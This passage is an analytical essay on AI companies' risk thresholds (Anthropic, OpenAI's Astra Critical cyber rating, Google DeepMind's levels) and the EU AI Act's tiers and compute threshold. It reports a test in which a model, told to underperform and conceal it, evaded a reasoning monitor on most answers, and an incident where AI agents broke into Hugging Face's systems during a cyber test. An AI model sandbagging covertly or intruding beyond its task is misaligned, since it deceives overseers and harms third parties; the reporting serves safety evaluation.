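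Those earlier measures are also the most commercially sensitive. Anthropic had the right to redact its non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

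Readers therefore have to trust METR. It kept control of its methods and conclusions, took no payment and disclosed possible conflicts of interest. One team member, for example, had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. But METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. And midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

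The determination of 10 November is even harder to assess because it rests on forecasts. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also announced the determination in a document for investors, who may find fast progress attractive, and a company has legal reasons not to hide a known risk from them. Those motives don't make the determination wrong, but outsiders have little evidence to judge it by. Anthropic could give METR a dated forecast and publish it a year later, when it would be less useful to competitors and people could compare it with what happened.

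### The case for an early warning

Under the earlier rule for safeguards, which treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the warning should trigger once the chance of a doubling exceeds 1%. With the same spread as in the 1.3 to 3 example, that happens when the central estimate reaches about 1.1. If a miss were only nine times as bad, the warning should trigger at about 1.4. August's estimate of 1.97 was ample reason to act on either assumption, so it didn't matter whether the estimate was above or below 2.

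Anthropic's rule is harder to trigger than this. People usually "expect" something when they think it more likely than not, so the rule may not be triggered while the chance of a doubling is 30% or 40%. Stating a probability in the policy would fix this without better measurement.

The downsides of a false alarm look modest. According to Zinner, Anthropic would at this stage record critical AI-development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems inside the company. It would also do ambitious security research, test its models systematically for misalignment and report its progress to outside reviewers. Most of these measures would be worth having even if AI progress had sped up by a factor of only 1.5.

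But delaying the monitoring could be risky. Anthropic warned investors that as AI does more of the company's research, the company may lose visibility into processes that people would then struggle to understand or control. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, though researchers reported early signs of such contributions. If that is right, people still understand most of the work, so this is a good time to set up the monitoring.

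The number also made Anthropic easier to challenge. METR could compare "less than a factor of 2" with 1.97 and object that the public wording was misleading, whereas critics of the biological weapons threshold have had to ask what result would count as crossing it. The warning's practical effect is less clear. When Anthropic declared the threshold met, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

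## OpenAI's High and Critical levels and Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, attach safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, and each company decides for itself which levels its models have reached. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had given any model its highest level.

### From four levels to two

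In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. Each category had two ratings, one before safeguards and one with safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

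OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels in April 2025, explaining that they had played no practical part in its work. Its 2023 rules did depend on the line between Medium and High, which survives as the High threshold, but not on the line between Low and Medium. Dropping the lower line removed no safeguard, but it did remove some information. If a model's cyber rating had risen from Low to Medium, the public would have known that the model could, for example, make skilled attackers twice as productive. Now a model just short of High gets the same result as one far below it.

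OpenAI also stopped rating models with safeguards in place, and now judges the safeguards in a separate report. This is better because safeguards usually make an ability harder to reach without removing it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to get round its cyber safety training. It would be odd to lower the model's ability rating to Medium because of those refusals. If refusals were the only protection and ten attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI adds other protections, such as programs that monitor conversations, but these aren't measures of the model's ability either.

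But the 2023 rule at least specified the level that safeguards had to achieve. The 2025 rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the standard for High "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough.

The two remaining names also changed meaning. In 2023 a model that helped an expert create any novel CBRN threat was at High. Now helping an expert create a novel biological threat counts only if the threat is highly dangerous, and it puts the model at Critical. Some models that would have been at High in 2023 might now be at neither level. In cybersecurity OpenAI made Critical easier to reach. One route to it used to require exploits "across all software projects", but the 2025 version requires them in "many" hardened systems.

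### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria. It handles that risk through usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and through investigations of influence operations.

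Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and pointed to the old definition of Critical, which described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2023 OpenAI itself had called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states", which seems to qualify as severe harm. OpenAI's argument works better for the lower levels. Medium covered content about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece, which society can answer over time. But OpenAI removed the whole category, including the extreme risk as well as the everyday one.

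Five months later, by contrast, Google DeepMind announced a new critical capability level for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The company still labels this level exploratory.

### The Critical wording, term by term

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity either by finding and exploiting software flaws that the maintainers don't yet know about ("zero-day" exploits) or by planning and carrying out whole attacks. A "hardened" system is one with extra defences.

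| Condition | Term | What an assessor has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | "tool-augmented" | Which tools the model gets, and how much computing time |
| | "functional" | Whether one success is enough or the exploit must work reliably |
| | "zero-day" | Whether a close variant of a known flaw counts |
| | "all severity levels" | Whether the model must find flaws of every grade or only be able to find the worst |
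| | "many" | Whether that means three systems or thirty |
| | "hardened" | Which defences must be switched on |
| | "real-world critical systems" | Whether a web browser is critical, or only things like power grids |
| | "without human intervention" | Whether people may choose targets or point out mistakes |
| Whole attacks | "devise and execute" | Whether success in a laboratory counts |
| | "end-to-end" | Where an attack begins and ends |
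| | "novel strategies" | Whether a new combination of old steps is novel |
| | "hardened targets" | Which defences count, and whether one target is enough |
| | "high level desired goal" | How much detail the instructions may contain |

If each of the eight terms in the first condition had just two reasonable readings, the condition would have 256 versions (2⁸). Most models would get the same result under all of them, but Astra does not.

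### The evidence on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, it decided that Astra met that level. Two days later, it released the model along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the results below. GPT-5.6 Sol is the earlier model OpenAI used for comparison, and Irregular is an outside security laboratory.

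| Kind of evidence | Result for Astra | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark of known flaws | 100% | Astra may have learned about some of the flaws in training |
| Private benchmark of flaws disclosed after its training data ends | Much better than GPT-5.6 Sol | 20 flaws, all in the same browser component |
| In-house challenges | 10 of 22, against 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI does not rely on this software for its main security |
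| Trials supervised by OpenAI's experts | Success against a browser and an operating system | Few targets |
| Irregular's tests on real software and hardware | 86 of 226, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No success against fully hardened targets |

The browser trial shows why the wording matters. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal defences. They asked Astra to adapt its work to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts gave no technical help, but a strict assessor might count noticing the problem and setting a new task as human intervention. When OpenAI announced its decision, it described Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than the one in its framework.

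Irregular's results raise a similar question about "hardened". Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as 35% (at 95% confidence, if the challenges were equally hard). Irregular also tested Astra without public internet access, whereas OpenAI's experts gave it web access and up to 64 helper agents.

An assessor who relied on Irregular's results and read "hardened" strictly could reasonably have concluded that Astra fell short. OpenAI's decision was still a sensible precaution, but it is less well supported as a measurement, because the published evidence doesn't establish "many" systems that were hardened in that strict sense.

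### What "cannot rule out" means

A finding of "cannot rule out" depends on the evidence about a model as well as on the model's capability. In the earlier example with a cut score of 50, an assessor could rule a level out only if the chance that the model was above the cut was less than 1%. Suppose the assessor also says that a model meets the level if that chance is more than 95%, and uses "cannot rule out" for everything in between. The test scores that separate these three findings then depend on how precise the tests are.

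| Standard error | Ruled out | Cannot rule out | Meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Below 38 | 38 to 58 | Above 58 |
| 2 points | Below 45 | 45 to 53 | Above 53 |

A model with an estimated score of 55 is in the "cannot rule out" range after rough tests and in the "meets" range after precise ones, even if the model hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened with Astra in August. Rough tests would also keep many harmless models in the "cannot rule out" range. With a standard error of 20 points, an assessor could rule the level out only for scores below about 3.

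The difference also had practical consequences. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, still described the update as future work. While OpenAI had merely "not ruled out" the Critical level, it paused work that didn't meet its new security rules and continued smaller training runs. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later it announced both that Astra was at Critical and that the safeguards were good enough for release, so the halt rule never visibly took effect.

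OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing costs of the work being monitored, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release. The level was only one reason for these steps. OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents, while taking a cyber test, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

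### How firm the other verdicts are

In its summary, OpenAI states that Astra "reaches" High in biology, with no more qualification than it gives the cyber level. But in the detailed section, it explains that treating Astra as High is a precaution. Astra passed OpenAI's marks on three of four tests, and OpenAI may retire two of those three because they have become too easy.

One of the three passes depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. On a 60-question test with a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as correct. These scores match 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. Leaving out the refusals, as the outside tester SecureBio does on its own tests, would give 86%. Counting them as correct is the cautious choice, because Astra might have answered those questions correctly if it had not refused.

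OpenAI set four provisional pass marks for the Critical level in biology and based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, about the panel size that Zieky and Perie recommend. Astra did not reach any of the four.

OpenAI also placed Astra below High for AI self-improvement. Astra scored 78.05% on one of the tests, in which models try to find real bugs in research experiments. That score equals 32 out of 41, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 88%, so the decimals are falsely precise.

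These negative findings are reliable only if Astra was trying. When OpenAI told it to underperform on a test and hide the fact, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the affected answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. The tests showed that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. A model can fake failure much more easily than success, so a finding that it meets a level is more reliable than a finding that it doesn't. Google also treats deliberate underperformance as a risk and covers it in a section of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

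### Google DeepMind's levels and early warnings

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has critical capability levels for severe harm and, since April 2026, "tracked" levels for significant but less severe harm. Its recommended security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

| Domain | Type of level | What the model can do | Security level |
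|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Tracked | Help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Case by case |
| CBRN weapons | Critical | Help the same people enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | 2+ |
| Cyber | Critical | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at that scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | Critical (exploratory) | Substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm at that scale | 2+ |
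| Stealth and situational awareness | Tracked | Evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Case by case |
| AI research | Critical (acceleration) | Help AI progress move substantially faster than it has historically | 3 |
| AI research | Critical (automation) | Replace any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | 4 |

Google defines its misuse levels by the harm an ability would add, while OpenAI mostly describes the ability itself, so Google's levels require an extra inference from ability to harm. For the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google studied past high-impact cyberattacks, worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how much AI could reduce it. Suppose an attack costs $1 million and a model cuts that to $600,000. To estimate the added expected harm, Google would also need to know how many more people would attack at the lower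 price and how often they would succeed.

Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to flag models that might reach those levels before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model still seems far from the critical level, Google may move the alert threshold instead. Moving it is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but if Google does so repeatedly, the threshold gives little warning.

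Google DeepMind's models have crossed the company's alert threshold for cyber capability more than once. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, recorded that one model had crossed it without reaching the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro did the same, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

The gap between an alert level and a critical level has to be larger than the biggest jump in ability between two assessments, but a developer can't know how big the next jump will be. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15% of the challenges and Astra solved 38%. If a developer had set an alert at 20% and a critical level at 35%, Sol would have been below both and Astra above both, so the alert would have given no advance warning. Testing partly trained models more often would help, and Google's framework allows for this.

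### The same model at both companies

A hypothetical model with the four abilities below would get different treatment at each company.

| Ability | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems by itself | Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | Critical if it adds severe expected harm: level 2+ security, and misuse safeguards before outside release |
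| Gives novices meaningful help with known biological weapons | High: stronger security, and misuse safeguards before release | Tracked or critical, depending on expected harm: misuse safeguards before outside release |
| Manipulates people in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | No level, only usage rules | Exploratory critical level: level 2+ security, and misuse safeguards before outside release |
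| Works as well as a mid-career research engineer for every researcher | High: stronger security | No level unless AI progress speeds up substantially |

The largest difference is in cybersecurity. Google's security rules protect a model from theft during development and after release, but its misuse levels require other safeguards only before outsiders get access. The Hugging Face incident shows that a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it. Google's tracked level for stealth may partly fill this gap. If a model can evade basic oversight, Google assesses the risk from sensitive internal uses and adds monitoring if necessary. A model that can break into hardened systems might well reach that level too.

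Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports an "emerging industry consensus" on the main cyber thresholds. Even if developers agreed completely on thresholds, these differences in what happens after a model crosses one would remain.

Competitors' behaviour can also change the response to a given level. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than that developer. Google may also consider weakly protected rival models when it decides whether a release adds much risk, but it has no equivalent condition that it remain more protective than its rivals. The same model could therefore face different requirements at different times.

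### Outside grades

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores what companies have written in their frameworks, and it gave Google DeepMind 10% for quantifying its thresholds. The Future of Life Institute also looks at what companies do. It listed three sets of hacking challenges in Google DeepMind's cyber evaluations, from undergraduate to professional level, and eight more challenges covering four skills.

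The two assessments are compatible, because a company can test its models in detail without stating clearly which results would cross a threshold. But they overlap too little to show whether independent graders would agree. A proper check would have both groups score the same documents on the same criteria, as the SPICE assessors did for software processes. Ranking the companies in the same order would be weak evidence of agreement, because two random rankings of three companies match one time in six.

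A difference of one percentage point between two companies' overall scores almost certainly means nothing. Suppose graders score each company's framework on 50 equally weighted criteria, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 points. The overall score then has a standard error of 2.8 points (20/√50), and the difference between two companies' scores has a standard error of 4 points. A gap of less than about 8 points could easily be noise. Averaging the criterion scores also treats the steps between ratings as equal, as averaging any ordinal ratings does.

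The written comments are more useful than the scores because a company can act on them. The 2025 assessment recommended that Google DeepMind specify what it meant by "sufficient uplift" and "severe scale", but the cyber level that Google published in April 2026 still uses both phrases without giving a figure for either.

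## The EU AI Act's risk tiers and compute threshold

The EU AI Act's risk levels are legally binding, whereas OpenAI and Google DeepMind write and apply their own. The Act sorts AI systems by use and general-purpose models by training compute.

### The tiers and their exemptions

| Tier | What puts a system there | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A list of banned practices | Social scoring | A ban |
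| High-risk | A list of sensitive uses, or product safety law that requires an outside check | Ranking job applicants | Risk management, documentation and human oversight |
| Transparency duties | Direct contact with people, or generated content | Chatbots | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Everything else | Spam filters | No new duties |

The Act doesn't define a "limited risk" tier, though the third row is widely known by that name. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves it out and counts three levels. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) counts four, but allows a system to be in the second and third rows at once, as a chatbot that interviews job applicants would be. The third row therefore adds a duty rather than marking a step between high and minimal risk. In a test of AI assistants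 described in *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), 33 of 48 answers failed when the assistants were asked to name the Act's risk categories. To pass, an answer that mentioned "limited risk" had to add that it isn't a legal definition.

A system's tier depends on the Act's exemptions as well as its lists. The Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. A system with a use on the high-risk list can be exempt from that tier if its provider judges that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Software that converts CVs to a standard format might therefore be exempt, while software that scores the applicants usually won't be.

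The duties for high-risk systems have not started. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The same law also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

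The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the high-risk rules and give practical examples so that companies and national authorities apply the rules consistently. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy.

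### Risk by definition and risk by list

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Nobody has to calculate this to find a system's tier, because legislators decided in advance which uses were dangerous enough to list. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk in the Commission's original impact assessment or its later guidelines. The Commission had concluded that it could not put a monetary value on harm to fundamental rights.

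Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act takes a "severity-first" approach. With some exceptions, it bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, even when harm is unlikely. The Act considers probability later, mainly by exempting listed systems that pose no significant risk. They add that the tiers also reflect the benefits of a use and the burden of regulating it, so two uses with equal expected harm could belong in different tiers.

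Ebers (2024) argues that parts of the Act are not truly risk-based, because the Act doesn't weigh benefits against risks, relies on little empirical evidence and doesn't classify systems case by case. In Ebers's view, this leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others. Gasiola and colleagues have an answer to the first objection, since the Act's exemptions make room for benefits. The third objection is harder to answer because a list, though more predictable than case-by-case assessment, puts a badly tested hiring tool and a well-tested one in the same tier.

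Companies have to assess probability when they claim an exemption or manage the risks of a high-risk system, and the probability they get depends on what they count as the event. If a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in each conversation, the chance of at least one such harm over a million independent conversations is 63%.

A company could also estimate the probability of harm as zero because it has seen none so far. But if it has recorded only 300 uses, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). Accepting such an estimate would also reward providers for collecting less data. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever interpretation gives them the lower tier, and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations.

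### Whether people choose the same tier

The first large attempt to apply the tiers was appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which used the draft law to classify 106 AI systems from ordinary business functions.

| Result | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. Much of the uncertainty came from undefined boundaries. For example, software that predicts when a machine will need maintenance is often not part of the machine, so it was unclear whether it could be a "safety component". appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk tier when in doubt, but its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most unclear cases could be low-risk.

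The final Act settled some of these questions, and the exemption for listed systems came after the earlier study. But *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute's study of 628 German AI startups under the final Act, still could not classify 69 of them (11%). One reason is that the tier depends on where customers use a product. Predictive maintenance may be low-risk in a factory and high-risk in a wind turbine, which can count as critical infrastructure. Of the other 559 startups, 25% had at least one high-risk use, though that figure may be too high because the researchers didn't consider the exemption.

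In that study, five language models voted on each startup before two people reviewed the result. The vote matched the final label for 501 of the 559 startups, or 90%. The reviewers saw the models' label before choosing their own, so the kappa of 0.84 implied by the published table of errors doesn't show the excellent agreement it would between independent raters. The models rated 57 startups too high, including 49 low-risk ones that they called high-risk, and only one too low.

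Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, asked five AI ethics experts to classify two systems. All five rated a hiring tool high-risk. For a medical imaging tool that also predicts body statistics from scans, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. The researchers had picked the second system because its classification was debatable. The experts were not lawyers, and two systems are too few to estimate how often people agree in general.

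Schnitzer and colleagues had 78 employees of one large company classify AI systems using an online questionnaire. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported trouble with particular questions, most often those about whether other EU product laws required an outside check. In the observed sessions, several people misclassified systems because they considered possible misuse instead of the intended use. Each person in these sessions classified a different system, so the results reveal common mistakes but can't show whether two people would agree on the same system.

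Automated classification is also less accurate for the lower tiers. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) scored a language model on written scenarios using F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The model scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, but only 0.65 for the "limited" tier. The Act describes the upper tiers in detail but is less explicit about the boundary between the lower two.

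Researchers have measured agreement more formally on related tasks. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories, and kappa for pairs of raters ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) had legal experts judge whether 120 fictional systems complied with the Act, with three experts per system. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.65, well below the 0.80 that Caban proposes for decisions about legal compliance. It would have been 0.79 without the most lenient and the harshest expert. In one credit-scoring case, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5 on a five-point scale.

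These results suggest that people agree on typical cases, such as hiring tools, but often disagree on borderline ones. A better test would have several lawyers independently classify the same hundred real systems, before and after reading the Commission's guidelines. That would also show whether the guidelines reduce disagreement.

### Cox on risk matrices

Many organisations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid whose rows and columns are categories such as "low" and "high". In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that these grids can give the same rating to very different risks and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

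A two-by-two matrix is enough to show both problems. In this matrix, a yearly probability above 50% counts as high, as does a loss above €50 million. A hazard is Low if neither its probability nor its loss is high, Medium if one is, and High if both are.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss (€ million) | Expected yearly loss (€ million) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5 | 0.25 | Low |
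| B | 45% | 45 | 20.25 | Low |
| C | 70% | 5 | 3.5 | Medium |
| D | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| E | 5% | 70 | 3.5 | Medium |

A and B are both rated Low, although B's expected loss is 81 times A's. C is rated higher than B, at Medium, although its expected loss is about a sixth of B's.

Hazards C, D and E illustrate Cox's most damaging result. For each of them, the probability in percent and the loss in millions of euros add up to 75, so the likelier hazards are milder. On that line, every hazard rated Low has an expected loss above €12.5 million, and every hazard rated Medium has one below it. Using the matrix to decide which of these hazards to tackle first would therefore be worse than tossing a coin. A negative correlation between probability and loss is plausible for AI, since chatbots constantly make small mistakes and catastrophes would be rare.

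The matrix is partly defensible, because expected loss isn't the only reasonable way to rank risks. A regulator who puts severity first might rate E above D, since a loss of €70 million could bankrupt a company that would survive one of €35 million. But that doesn't justify rating C above D, because C's loss is the smallest of the three.

Matrices are easier to defend as a common format for discussion. An engineer and a lawyer filling one in have to state how likely they think a harm is separately from how bad they think it would be, and others can challenge what they recorded. Two departments that use the same grid may also treat similar cases more consistently. These benefits come mostly from filling in the grid, so an organisation can keep them and still compare the underlying estimates when it sets priorities. Cox recommended using matrices cautiously and explaining the judgements behind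 them.

Cox's critique applies only partly to the Act. The Act assigns systems to tiers using lists, so no formula can reverse the tiers' order. But it puts a hiring tool that screens 50 applicants a year in the same high-risk tier as one that screens five million, which is the same loss of information as with hazards A and B. The full critique applies when a company uses a risk matrix to manage the risks of a high-risk system.

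### Who decides what risk is acceptable

The Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet the duties for models with systemic risk. Developers who follow it define risk tiers for each such risk, mainly by what a model can do. These tiers therefore resemble the companies' own capability thresholds and have the same difficulties. Developers also estimate the probability and severity of harm, and a risk matrix is one acceptable format. Cox's results apply directly to those estimates.

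Developers who sign the Code decide how much systemic risk is acceptable and justify their criteria to the EU's AI Office. Providers of high-risk systems must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, and they make the first judgment of what that level is. The argument for letting companies decide is that they know their systems best and that a fixed limit would soon be out of date, while the objection is that a company profits from a lenient limit and other people suffer much of the harm. Gasiola and colleagues regard the choice of method as political and expect companies to underrate their systems' risks if they choose the method alone.

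Measuring risk takes technical knowledge, but deciding how much of it the public should bear does not, so it would be better for a public body to set the limit and for companies to supply estimates that outsiders can check. Aviation regulators do something like this, but estimates of AI risk are still too uncertain to hold a company to a numerical limit.

### A precise number for systemic risk

A developer whose general-purpose model passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose such risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing them.

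The compute threshold stands in for "high-impact capabilities", a much vaguer concept that the Act defines as capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, but the threshold stays at 10²⁵ operations until the Commission changes it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold covered very few models when negotiators agreed on it in 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, many of them no longer among the most advanced.

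Developers can estimate training compute in two ways. The first uses the model's design. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The second multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved.

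The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept compute estimates with an error of up to 30%. A model with a reported 9 × 10²⁴ operations could therefore have used anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range that spans the threshold. This error matters less than the much larger uncertainty in inferring a model's ability from its compute.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests it beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks, so a rule based only on compute would put the weaker model in the stricter category.

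A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ in two years. The interval puts that figure anywhere from 4 × 10²³ to 3 × 10²⁴, which is too wide a range to schedule adjustments to the threshold with much confidence. Reasoning models also gain ability from extra computing when people use them, which a training threshold doesn't count.

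The threshold is best defended as an easy first filter. Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need, whereas testing for dangerous abilities is slow and comes later. Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute on these grounds in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They would use it to pick out models for closer scrutiny, but not as the sole basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs.

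The more harm a missed dangerous model does, the more accurate the filter has to be. Imagine 200 new models, 10 of them dangerous, and a threshold that sends 40 for full testing, including 9 of the dangerous ones. It spares 159 harmless models and misses one dangerous one. If a miss is again 99 times as bad as a needless precaution, the filter is worth having, because it avoids 159 needless precautions and the miss does only as much harm as 99. If it still sent 40 models but missed two dangerous ones, it would avoid 158 needless precautions, and the misses would do as much harm as 198. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is therefore essential, because it can catch some of the misses.

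No developer is publicly known to have kept a model's training compute below 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid the Act. DeepSeek-V3 is well below the threshold, but limited access to chips and the wish to save money are enough to explain that. Deliberate avoidance would be hard to prove, because a developer trying to save money and one trying to escape regulation may build the same model.

### Chips built to fit an export limit

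Designing a product to stay under a numerical limit is much better documented for the chips that train AI models. In October 2022 the US restricted exports to China of chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers they use) and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with slower links, and later the H800, a similar version of the H100.

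| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |

Nvidia said openly that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control". The slower links made the chips less suitable for large training runs, which was part of the rule's purpose. But the H800 was legal even though its processing score was more than three times that of the banned A100, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

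The US dropped link speed from the test in October 2023, which brought both chips under the restrictions. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said of any chip redesigned around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a processing score of less than half the limit but faster memory than the H100, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US required a licence for the H20 too, but relaxed the policy a few months later.

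An AI developer who stayed below 10²⁵ operations would be less certain of avoiding regulation than Nvidia was in 2022. The export rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, and officials took a year to close that gap. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a single model without changing the threshold, so a developer who trained a highly capable model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations could still face the full set of duties. That protection depends on the AI Office noticing such models, which requires the capability testing that the compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.
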